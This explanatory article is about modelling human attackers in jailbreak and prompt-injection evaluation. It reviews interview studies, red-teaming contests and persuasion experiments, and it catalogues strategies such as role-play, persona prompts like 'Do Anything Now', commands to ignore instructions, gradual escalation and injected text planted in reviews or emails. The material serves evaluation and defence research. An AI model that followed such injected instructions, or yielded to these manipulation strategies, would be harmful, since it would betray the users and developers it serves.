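# Modelling human attackers in red-teaming and jailbreak evaluation

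## What does it mean to model a human attacker?

Companies train AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, and some people try to get around the refusals. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. Modelling human attackers means describing these people well enough to predict what they will try, or at least to imitate it in a test.

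Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and has told it never to give away an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The reader then carries out a trivial jailbreak by asking the chatbot to play the murderer's landlady, gossiping with a neighbour a week after the trial, and it names the murderer.

Now suppose the chatbot also summarises readers' reviews, and a local author has added a line to his own review telling any AI to recommend his book, so a reader who wanted a summary gets an advertisement. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model set aside the instructions of the developer or user it is working for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a jailbreak by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt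 injection a third party works against the user. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as separate steps of an attack. Injection puts the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and jailbreaking gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. A single planted text can do both.

If the library asks its staff to spend an afternoon trying to extract endings, the staff are red-teaming: attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its failures. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that AI red teams often look for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour. The number that tends to come out of such an exercise is an attack success rate, and it has two meanings. Say that the staff try for ten endings with ten messages each, and that 20 of the 100 messages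 bring out a murderer's name, spread over eight of the novels. The rate is 20% if the library counts attempts and 80% if it counts goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a share of attacks, whereas the figures that researchers report are shares of goals. (Whether either figure is a valid measure of safety is a further question.)

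*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts with a request $P_{\rm harm}$ that the model would refuse, applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$, and sends the result, $P_{\rm j} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\rm harm})$. A human or automated judge then compares the model's reply with $P_{\rm harm}$ rather than $P_{\rm j}$, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. In the library example, the judge should check whether the reply names the murderer, regardless of how convincing it is as gossip.

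### Four choices

That definition applies only after somebody has chosen a request and a way of transforming it. A person reaches that point through a series of choices, four of which are useful to separate.

The attacker picks a target, meaning the model, system or account to attack. Suppose a library's chatbot must not reveal the endings of novels. A bookshop's chatbot may run on the same model with looser instructions, so someone who only wants to know an ending has no reason to start with the library's, unless the difficulty appeals to them. The attacker also has a goal, the forbidden output or action they want, such as one murderer's name, every ending in the catalogue, or just a screenshot of the chatbot breaking its rule. The attacker then chooses a strategy, the general approach, such as role-play, persuasion (claiming to be the novel's editor) or disguising the request. A strategy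 is much broader than a prompt, so a hundred differently worded role-plays about a landlady count as one strategy.

A model of a human attacker also has to specify when the attacker stops. This is easy to overlook, but it can greatly change the success rate. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. This assumes independent attempts, which is doubtful for people who read each refusal and change something, but more attempts should still raise the chance of success.

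Across all attackers, these choices produce an attack distribution, which is how attempts are spread over targets, goals, strategies and attackers. The choices also constrain one another. Someone who wants to get the ending of an obscure novel can attack only chatbots that have that information, and someone who knows only one trick will tend to pursue goals it can achieve.

### Three kinds of attacker model

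An attacker model explicitly describes attackers' goals, access, knowledge and budget, and how they make choices. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a similar description, called a probabilistic threat model, which specifies criteria for success, a probability distribution over attack goals, and attack conditions such as resources and information. A model of human attackers also needs the proportions of people who choose each target and strategy, and some account of when they quit.

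Writing the assumptions down lets other people dispute them. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, sets out a threat model intended to "represent a realistic attacker". This attacker may replace one search result or alter a few unimportant files, but not privileged ones. It can query the model under attack only a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes sees the full record of what the model did, often with the probabilities the model assigned to its output. A critic could object that an outsider attacking a commercial product would probably see much less.

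The simplest attacker model is a fixed list of prompts, though evaluators often don't think of it as a model. An evaluator collects prompts that worked on earlier systems, sends each one to the new system and counts the successes. This models a person who ignores every reply and stops when the list ends. The approach takes little effort, and two laboratories can compare results on the same list. Its limit, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains for prompt injection, is that the attack strings are chosen before the defence is deployed. The test therefore measures whether a defence recognises known attacks, not whether it still works when an attacker rewords them.

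A worst-case attacker knows the defence and chooses the best attack against it. Nasr and colleagues argue for this standard and also give the attacker ample computing power, because the aim is to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They trace the assumption that the attacker knows the defence to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing in 1883. The attacker may have the model's internal parameters, its output with probabilities attached, or only the text, so "worst case" always means worst for a stated level of access. A defence that survived this attacker would survive all weaker ones with the same access. But a tester can only try attacks that somebody has thought of, so a real test gives a lower bound on what the worst-case attacker could achieve. And when a defence fails, its owner still doesn't know how many people would have found the hole.

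An analyst answers that last question with a behavioural model, which is fitted to what people do. The idea comes largely from security games, a branch of game theory. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2016) surveys the field. In these games, a defender has fewer guards than sites and commits to a randomised patrol. An attacker observes the patrol and picks a site. A perfectly rational attacker would multiply the reward at each site by the chance that it is unguarded, subtract the penalty multiplied by the chance of meeting a guard, and choose the site with the highest result. A behavioural model instead uses the weights for guards, rewards and penalties that best fit people's recorded choices. It then predicts the probability of an attack on each site, usually through quantal response, a rule under which people choose better options more often,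 but not always.

*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists limited senses, cognitive biases, partial knowledge of the problem and vaguely defined goals as reasons people depart from the optimum. All of these seem plausible for somebody typing at a chatbot. De Nittis and Trovò find behavioural models most useful in settings like poaching, where attackers strike often, put little effort into each attempt, do not study the defences for long beforehand, and leave plenty of data behind. Jailbreaking seems closer to poaching than to an assault on an airport, although the companies that run the models hold most of the data. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) warns that methods that avoid modelling behaviour altogether can beat quantal ones when the behavioural parameters are inaccurate.

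### Expected success

A single formula accommodates all three kinds of attacker:

$$R = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} p(t,s)\, q(t,s)$$

Here $p(t,s)$ is the share of all attempts that use strategy $s$ on target $t$, so the values of $p$ add up to one, and $q(t,s)$ is the chance that one such attempt succeeds. $R$ is then the chance that an attempt drawn at random from all attempts succeeds, which makes it a success rate per attempt rather than per goal. The formula has no separate index for goals, so each $q$ is an average over whatever attackers want from that target when they use that strategy.

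$R$ adapts a formula from *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), in which Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability that a specific target suffers a specific kind of attack in a given period, vulnerability is the probability of damage if the attack occurs, and consequence is the expected size of that damage. $R$ leaves out consequence, so it counts a spoiled novel and a usable weapon design equally. It also uses shares where RAND uses probabilities over time, so anyone who wants the expected number of successes must multiply $R$ by the number of attempts.

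The same idea appears in software testing. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) define a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies, and advise testers to choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies. An attack distribution is an operational profile that covers only the inputs from people trying to break the system.

Consider two models, A and B, and two strategies, with numbers invented for the purpose. Model A gives way to role-play in 20% of attempts and to a rare technical method in 2%. Model B gives way to role-play in 5% and to the technical method in 40%. Each model is a single target, so the sum runs over strategies alone. If 90% of attempts are role-play, then for A

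$$R = 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.182$$

and for B

$$R = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.085.$$

Model A fails more than twice as often. If the two strategies are equally common, the order reverses.

| Assumed attackers (invented figures) | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, all role-play | 20% | 5% |
| 90% role-play, 10% technical | 18.2% | 8.5% |
| 50% role-play, 50% technical | 11% | 22.5% |
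| Worst case: always the better strategy | 20% | 40% |

Every row has the same models but different attackers, and the models' safety ranking reverses when role-play makes up about 72% of attempts. An evaluator who reports that A is safer than B, or the reverse, is therefore also making a claim about attackers, perhaps without noticing.

When attackers stop also affects $p$, because $p$ is a share of attempts, not of people. If nine of ten attackers try role-play once and leave, while the tenth makes nine attempts with the technical method, then 90% of attackers use role-play but half of the attempts are technical. Using the 90% from a survey of attackers would make B look like the safer model, while using the share of attempts in the logs would favour A.

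The attack distribution also determines how much a test can reveal about $q$. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considers a small program with two branches of equal length. If the tests send 99% of runs down one branch and real use then splits evenly, his worst-case bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold, because the tests barely covered the other branch. The bound does not change if the tests split evenly and real use is uneven. For the two models, this suggests that copying the attackers' proportions exactly may be a poor way to allocate tests. An evaluator can try the rare method often enough to estimate its $q$ precisely, then apply the realistic $p$ when calculating the results.

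All of this treats $p$ as fixed. The analogy with ordinary software breaks down here because attackers, unlike ordinary users, look for the input that fails. Suppose B's developer closes the role-play weakness completely. If 90% of attempts are role-play, the formula predicts that B's failure rate will drop from 8.5% to 4%. But if a quarter of the role-play attempts become technical ones, the technical share rises to 32.5% and B fails in 13% of attempts, which is worse than before the repair.

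Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this objection to the threat-times-vulnerability approach in general. They imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, skips the bottom two as unlikely to work, and carries out the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker knows it. When a critic complained about their toy examples, Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that a small example is enough to disprove a general claim. The same reply applies to models A and B. The invented figures disprove the claim that one model must be safer than another whoever attacks, but they don't show how often real models switch order when the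 attacker changes.

Despite the objection, the formula still holds at any given moment. Using it to forecast requires a theory of how $p$ changes when $q$ does, which has to come from observing people.

An evaluator can roughly estimate $q$ by trying each strategy many times. Estimating $p$ requires data on what attackers actually do, and the attackers who matter most have good reason to hide it. Interviews with jailbreakers and logs of public contests may not represent the wider population, because they cover people who are willing to talk or who like to compete. The same person may also choose different strategies for a cash prize than out of curiosity. When a strategy stops working, people may find the next one themselves or wait for somebody to post it. A language model that can find another model's vulnerabilities may not use strategies in the same proportions as human attackers.

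## Who tries to jailbreak AI models, and which strategies do they use?

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 people who had been making language models break their rules. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when the activity had no settled name. Interviewees called it prompt engineering, red teaming, hacking, gaming and, in one case each, alchemy and spellcasting.

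The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. They interviewed each person by video for about an hour and invited them to attack a model on screen while explaining what they were doing. They analyzed the transcripts using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which an analyst labels passages, groups the labels, and builds an explanation from the groups instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

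### Motives

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One would start by idly wondering whether a model would do something, then notice that an hour or two had passed. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported the same enjoyment a few months later. Some interviewees had a more serious purpose. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its models under control, since a clever opponent could break them immediately.

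Work and recognition also mattered to some interviewees. Some worked on company red teams or researched AI security, and one said he hoped someone would hire him to do it. Another had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw.

People's motives affect the goals they choose. Interviewees who played for fun set themselves challenges such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead, and they had no use for the answer. People who want something to post need an output that looks funny or shocking in a screenshot. The professionals looked for leaked passwords, bias, abusive language and falsehoods, and several interviewees doubted that the offensive outputs that drew the most press attention were the most harmful. A log of hobbyists' attempts would therefore probably be full of absurd and rude goals. A company worried about fraud or weapons could use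 it to learn how people get past refusals, but would learn much less about what dangerous people ask for.

Motives also affect when people stop. Most interviewees outside the professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it, and they stopped when the output seemed good enough. Hobbyists often just wanted the model to comply, but someone who needs working malware has to keep going if the model complies and the code doesn't run. Whether a conversation counts as a successful attack therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

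The line between hobbyists and professionals was thin at the time. Professional red-teamers had an invitation-only chat group, but one team started with a methodical academic framework, then began again and did what Twitter users were doing, a member told Inie and colleagues. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a more recent talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of a team that attacks models uses the time the team needs to break a model as a rough measure of its safety. The speaker says that some safeguards have improved considerably, although all remain vulnerable, and that jailbreaking looks very easy on Twitter and perhaps very hard in companies' papers. Both impressions could be accurate, because people post their successes and rarely mention the twenty attempts that came before.

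None of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed admitted to wanting to do harm. The researchers include the absence of malice in their definition of red-teaming, and they acknowledge that a criminal was unlikely to confess to them. The interviews are a poor basis for concluding that jailbreakers are harmless, because the researchers recruited people who publish their attacks under a name or a familiar handle. Of the 28, 24 were men and half had a graduate degree. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, or did not describe themselves as men, and only four agreed to talk.

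Such a sample would include few people who keep their methods private, work in forums in other languages, or tried once and gave up. It would also include few criminals, who may attack quite different models.

### From techniques to strategies

Inie and colleagues found 35 techniques in the interviews and grouped them into 12 strategies and five broad categories. The library chatbot that must never reveal an ending can illustrate all five. A reader who wants the murderer's name could ask for it in a cipher. This falls under language, as do computer code, changes of tone and commands to ignore earlier instructions. Rhetoric covers tactics that might work on a person, such as distraction or starting with a small request and building up to a larger one. The reader could also describe a country where giving away endings is good manners (possible worlds), or ask for the story as a poem or a forum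 post (fictionalising). Stratagems exploit how the system works. The reader might keep requesting new replies until one contains the name, or ask the chatbot how to phrase the question.

This catalogue describes what people do, but not how often they do it. Inie and colleagues mostly decline to count, arguing that a grounded theory maps a range of behaviour and that a technique used by one person is still a technique. In the formula for expected success, they list the possible values of $s$ but give no values for $p$.

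The catalogue is also out of date, since many of its techniques had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the study appeared. This is partly because the community shares its methods so openly that developers can see what to fix. Strategies seem to last longer than individual techniques. One interviewee expected attacks that exploit ambiguity about what is appropriate to keep working longer than plain commands to ignore the rules. This seems plausible, since it is easier to train a model to disregard one kind of command than to judge which stories about murder are harmless.

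For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gathered 448 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat groups and code repositories, and sorted them by strategy. Of these, 218 asked the model to simulate another AI with fewer restrictions, 141 used other forms of role-play, and only 10 disguised the attacker's purpose as research or a joke. The researchers ran the prompts against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, and counted every reply short of a refusal as a success, which is a generous standard. Simulated-AI prompts were about 22 times as common as disguised-purpose prompts, but their success rate was only six percentage points higher, at 27% of replies compared with 21%.

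These proportions aren't a reliable measure of how often attackers use each strategy. Yu and colleagues kept every variant of well-known prompts, which raises the count for simulated AIs, and dropped prompts that forum users had voted down. People also have more reason to post a long template that works with many requests than a one-line excuse that anybody can make up and that may fit only one request. The simulated-AI prompts averaged about 360 words, and the disguised purposes about 40. When Yu and colleagues later watched people attack a model, disguised purposes were among the most common strategies.

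### Novices and experts

The user study had 92 participants, recruited through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT. Participants rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who rated themselves 5 or lower were classed as "novices" and the other 46 as "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as often as they liked and leave whenever they wanted, and everyone received a $15 gift card. Human annotators scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer).

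Experts reached scores of 2 and 3 more often, and some novices never got past a refusal. The researchers chart the scores but do not give a success rate for either group, so the size of the experts' advantage is hard to estimate. They conclude that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores.

The groups differed more clearly in their methods. Of the 46 novices, 39 typed in the forbidden request unchanged, compared with 11 of the experts, and all of these direct requests failed. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and failed again. Experts tended to skip this stage and go straight to prompts they had seen elsewhere. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts (95.3%) imitated existing prompts, sometimes down to the characters' names. The count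 and percentage don't match, since 41 of 46 is 89.1% and 95.3% would fit a group of 43, but either figure means that nearly all the experts imitated existing prompts.

Novices came up with similar strategies on their own, and theirs were more varied. One pattern that the researchers had not found online was to claim that the fake story would protect somebody, and each participant who tried it got at least one detailed reply. The researchers suggest that novices were more inventive because they knew fewer examples. If so, expertise in this study was largely knowledge of what others had published, which helps attackers avoid hopeless attempts but may also narrow what they think of trying.

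The mix of novices and experts can therefore change the success rate per attempt even if everyone eventually succeeds. A novice who fails twice with direct requests and then succeeds has a rate of one in three, whereas an expert who succeeds on the first attempt has a rate of 100%. Participants were also fairly persistent, although they earned nothing extra for continuing. Yu and colleagues later reused 766 failed prompts from the study in another experiment, which implies an average of at least eight failures per person.

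The novices might have had less success with other goals, because their task was probably easy. In the researchers' tests of the collected prompts, requests for misinformation avoided a refusal in 31% to 40% of replies, depending on the strategy, compared with 4% to 16% for requests for sexually explicit material. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than current models. The label "expert" overstates the skill of some of that group, since few participants rated themselves 8 or above and nobody checked the ratings.

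### Popularity and success

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming challenge with a wider range of goals. The participants were 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each had a two-hour session. Their target was Minerva, a language model with seven billion parameters (small by commercial standards) that Sapienza researchers developed for Italian and English. The organisers assigned students to nine tasks, which included eliciting gender bias, obtaining harmful information and extracting a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial messages in each. The attack succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%).

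The researchers labelled every conversation using seven families of strategies. "Data poisoning" here means filling the conversation with misleading material, although the term usually means tampering with a model's training data.

| Strategy family | What the attacker does | Conversations that used it | Success rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or the request a fictional or harmless setting | 696 (51.0%) | 15.1% |
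| Conflicting goals | Gives the model an aim that competes with refusing | 624 (45.7%) | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 289 (21.2%) | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency | 250 (18.3%) | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Prepares the ground with small steps, examples or false premises | 198 (14.5%) | 17.2% |
| Encoding | Disguises the wording | 139 (10.2%) | 9.4% |
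| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority over the model | 100 (7.3%) | 11.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many conversations combined families. The table leaves out two groups of conversations. In 110 conversations, students used no technique, and 6.4% of these succeeded. In 51, they used triggers that earlier researchers had found by computer, and 23.5% of these succeeded, the highest rate of any group.

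The strategies' ranking by popularity differed from their ranking by success. Students used impersonation and fiction three and a half times as often as data poisoning, which worked slightly better. Their choices were still reasonable. Conversations with impersonation or fiction succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those without it, and the two least popular families of strategies were also the two least successful.

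The difference between 9.4% for encoding and 17.2% for data poisoning might be luck. The figures come from 13 successes in 139 conversations and 34 in 198. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.04, so two equally effective families would differ at least this much about one time in 25. However, that test assumes that somebody picked these two families in advance. They are the best and worst of seven, and even seven equally effective families would have a best and a worst. A test of all seven together gives

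$$\chi^2 \approx 8.0,\quad 6 \text{ degrees of freedom},\quad p \approx 0.24,$$

which means that chance alone would produce a spread this wide in roughly a quarter of such challenges. This calculation is approximate, because the families overlap. It also treats the conversations as independent, although each student produced about 28 of them, and a few skilled or stubborn students could have shifted a family's rate a good deal.

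So the small sample could explain the whole difference in success between families. It is much less likely to explain the difference in popularity, 696 conversations against 139. The data also support the simpler claim that using a technique helps. Conversations with some technique succeeded 14.2% of the time, more than double the rate without one (p ≈ 0.02).

Self-selection is harder to rule out. The students were taking a course and worked on assigned tasks, so they were less self-selected than people who seek out jailbreaking forums. But they chose their own strategies, and may have chosen different ones for easy and hard tasks. One task, getting around arbitrary restrictions, had a success rate of 48%. A family of strategies that succeeded 48% of the time on that task and 9.4% of the time on every other task would reach 17.2% overall if only about a fifth of its conversations came from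 the easy task. Students may also have saved encoding for when everything else had failed, which would make it look less effective than it is.

The popularity figures also depend on how the researchers defined their categories. Giarrusso and colleagues group the harmless-purpose excuse with role-play, whereas Yu and colleagues treat disguised intent as a separate category. Students used the harmless-purpose excuse 51 times alone and 240 times in combination, so moving it to another category could substantially lower the 51.0% figure.

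Success rates also differ widely between techniques in the same family. Conflicting goals succeeded 11.9% of the time, but one technique in that family, dictating how the model's reply must begin, reached 31.1% in combined attacks. "Do Anything Now", a persona prompt that had circulated since the early days of ChatGPT, worked in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%), though with so few attempts its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 53%. An evaluator who knew only that attackers favour role-play would still have to decide which role-plays to test, and that decision could matter more than the choice of family.

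### What works when researchers write the prompts

An experiment can avoid the problem of people choosing different strategies for different tasks by assigning the strategies. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (the suggestion that other people do the same) and unity (a shared identity, such as family). For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not.

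They sent these prompts to GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, asking for help with making six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and type of prompt, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. It increased for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19.

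People sometimes confuse this experiment with a smaller one in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which tested only GPT-4o mini. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model to insult the user or explain how to make restricted substances, and persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. (The 2026 account of this earlier experiment gives 33.4% and 72.1%, and mentions only the insults.) Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own magazine, takes the smaller effect in 2026 as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That may be true, but the researchers also changed the requests and the prompts, and either change could have reduced the effect.

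The magazine also writes that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. In the pooled figures, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.9. Most readers will take "odds" to mean probability, which rose by a factor of about 1.45.

With 126,000 conversations, chance hardly affects the overall averages. But the conversations used only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers warn that the effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle. Even among the control prompts, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on the principle they were paired with. The control for social proof was meant to be neutral, but it mentioned that university courses commonly discuss the topic, and its 57% compliance rate was higher than the rates for the persuasive prompts based on authority, liking, reciprocity and unity.

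The choice of substances also limits what the figures show. After a pilot, the researchers picked substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes sense for detecting an effect, since persuasion can't raise a compliance rate that is already 100%, but it means that the 51.3% rate applies to requests of middling difficulty. Persuasion might be far less effective on requests that models almost always refuse, and developers tend to worry most about those requests.

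The experiment gives good evidence that persuasion works, but no evidence of how often attackers use it. In the formula's terms, the researchers measured $q$ but set $p$ themselves, at one seventh for each principle. Other proportions would have produced a different average. The success rate on these requests would have been 26% if all attackers had used flattery, the tactic in the liking prompts, and 83% if all had used commitment. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Lennart Meincke as saying that people may not need to be security experts to misuse models, and the results support him, since anyone can flatter a chatbot. But only observation can show whether people without expertise would choose the tactics that work.

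Commitment had the largest effect of the seven, a rise from 47% to 83%. In these prompts, the researchers made a related, milder request before the real one. Three years earlier, one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had described the same approach, moving gradually from a modest plan for acquiring paper clips towards turning the whole world into them. A participant in Yu and colleagues' study suggested it after the sessions, where the rule that each attempt had to be a new conversation had prevented it. Yu and colleagues tried it briefly on GPT-3.5, and the model began to refuse halfway through. The students in Rome did better, succeeding in 12 of the 36 conversations where gradual escalation was the only technique.

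Those 36 conversations are a small part of 1,364, while role-play featured in 331 combined attacks. The students may not have known how well escalation was working for others, or they may have been trying to save effort. Escalation takes planning and can fail at the final step, after several messages. A role-play can succeed or fail with the first message, so a student with two hours and an assigned task could reasonably prefer it.

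## How do attackers choose what to attack?

The students in Rome all attacked Minerva, on tasks the organisers assigned, so their conversations don't show what they would have chosen themselves. Attackers choose a system and a goal, in either order. Someone who wants one particular ending can try every available chatbot, but an attacker who wants to embarrass the library has to attack the library's own.

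### Thirteen models under false names

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest in which participants could switch freely between AI systems. The AI security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. The targets were AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or editing code. The 13 models came from nine companies and included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attack was an indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

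The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with an ordinary task, a place to plant text and a harmful action. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email, trying to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The assistant's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack. In most scenarios a program checked whether the assistant had carried out the action, and a language model scored how well the attack was concealed in the reply.

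Participants could watch how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. They report rates per attempt, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action the agent had to take, so they had better information than most real attackers.

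### Fifty busy people

The 50 busiest participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 80 attempts and two or three successes for each of the others.

Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The figures show the influence but are weaker evidence of skill. If the same 50 people made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, then they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and had more successes mainly because they made 60 times as many attempts. However, the 50 people with the most attempts may not be quite the same as the 50 with the most successes, and heavy users may have moved on to harder scenarios after finishing the easy ones, which would hide their skill.

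One person's discovery could also affect the results for many models. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. All 63 came from one participant, who had presented the whole interaction as a simulation. Three of the four smaller groups also had a single author each. The success counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants found templates that worked widely.

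As with the students in Rome, attempts by the same person aren't independent, so the success rates are less certain than they would be with 271,588 independent attempts. The researchers give a range of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, but rerunning the contest with 50 different enthusiasts could easily produce a rate outside it.

### Did people go after the weak models?

Most of the models drew between 130 and 160 participants, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had attracted twice as many people as Claude Opus 4.5, it might have looked weaker only because it was more likely to face a skilled attacker. Since the numbers were similar, they argue that the difference probably lies in the models.

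Participants in the contest didn't know which model was which, so the same finding is not evidence that attackers don't seek out weak targets. The site gave each participant a different set of random false names, listed the models alphabetically under those names, and preselected the one at the top. Somebody who had heard that Gemini was easy could not look for it, and anyone who left the menu alone attacked a randomly chosen model.

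A rough calculation shows how far chance alone could explain the numbers. If all 13 models drew about 145 people, the average participant tried about four of them. Suppose that everyone had picked models at random, so that each person tried any given model with a probability of 145 in 464. The standard deviation of the number of people per model would then be

$$\sqrt{464 \times 0.3125 \times 0.6875} \approx 10,$$

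so nearly all the models should land between 125 and 165. The reported range of 130 to 160 looks just like that. People who would have flocked to the weakest model had they known its name could have produced the same figures.

Participants could still learn from experience, even though the models had false names. A participant who made 50 attempts on each model, with the average chance of success each time, would have had a 99% chance of at least one success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 22% chance against Claude Opus 4.5. The busiest participants must have noticed which of their models were easier to break. But the number of people per model is a poor measure of their preferences, because it counts someone who tried a model once the same as someone who sent it a thousand attacks.

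The number of attempts would be a better measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000, which might suggest that people drifted away from the model they kept failing to break. But the average was roughly 20,000, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, received no more than an equal share. With only 13 models, a correlation would also have to reach about 0.55 to be significant in a standard test, so a moderate preference for weak models could go undetected.

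Prize rules also affect which models attackers choose. In an earlier contest, whose rules appear in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a success counted only once for each combination of participant, model and forbidden behaviour. Once participants had broken an easy model on every behaviour, they had to move to another to earn more. They also risked disqualification if they tried to work out the models' real names. The contest had 22 models and 44 behaviours, according to Gray Swan (2025). In an interview with one leading participant, Gray Swan reports that he finished with 924 distinct successes, tied for first place and ranked fourth on speed. At least four people therefore had exactly 924, which is 42 for each of the 22 models, so they had probably run out of things to break.

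Those four people attacked strong and weak models alike because the rules rewarded both equally. If the 2026 contest used a similar rule, we could infer even less about participants' preferences from their even spread. Other rules encourage attackers to choose hard targets. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest on a simulated email assistant in which each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level, and teams earned bonus points for solving levels that few others had solved. Players of the online game Tensor Trust had little reason to prefer one account to another because they picked from about ten with similar balances. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, researchers can state what each target is worth.

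### Goals

Participants in the 2026 contest could choose among scenarios, but someone else had written every goal. To study goals that people came up with themselves, researchers usually start with the dataset from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, who were free to decide what kind of harm to pursue. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler content that was unethical but not violent.

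That range describes what the attackers got, which depends on the model as well as on what they wanted, so learning what people want to attack requires counting failed attempts too. If half of the workers had asked for insults and half for help with fraud, and the model had refused only the fraud, the harmful outputs would have contained only insults. The workers attacked language models of three sizes and four types. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. A worker with the same goal could therefore get a harmful output from one model and a refusal from another.

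The dataset is also a poor guide to malicious users today. The models of 2022 could not run a hacking operation, so there was no use in asking them to. And a paid worker who has to think of something harmful will probably choose the first thing that comes to mind, even if they have no use for it.

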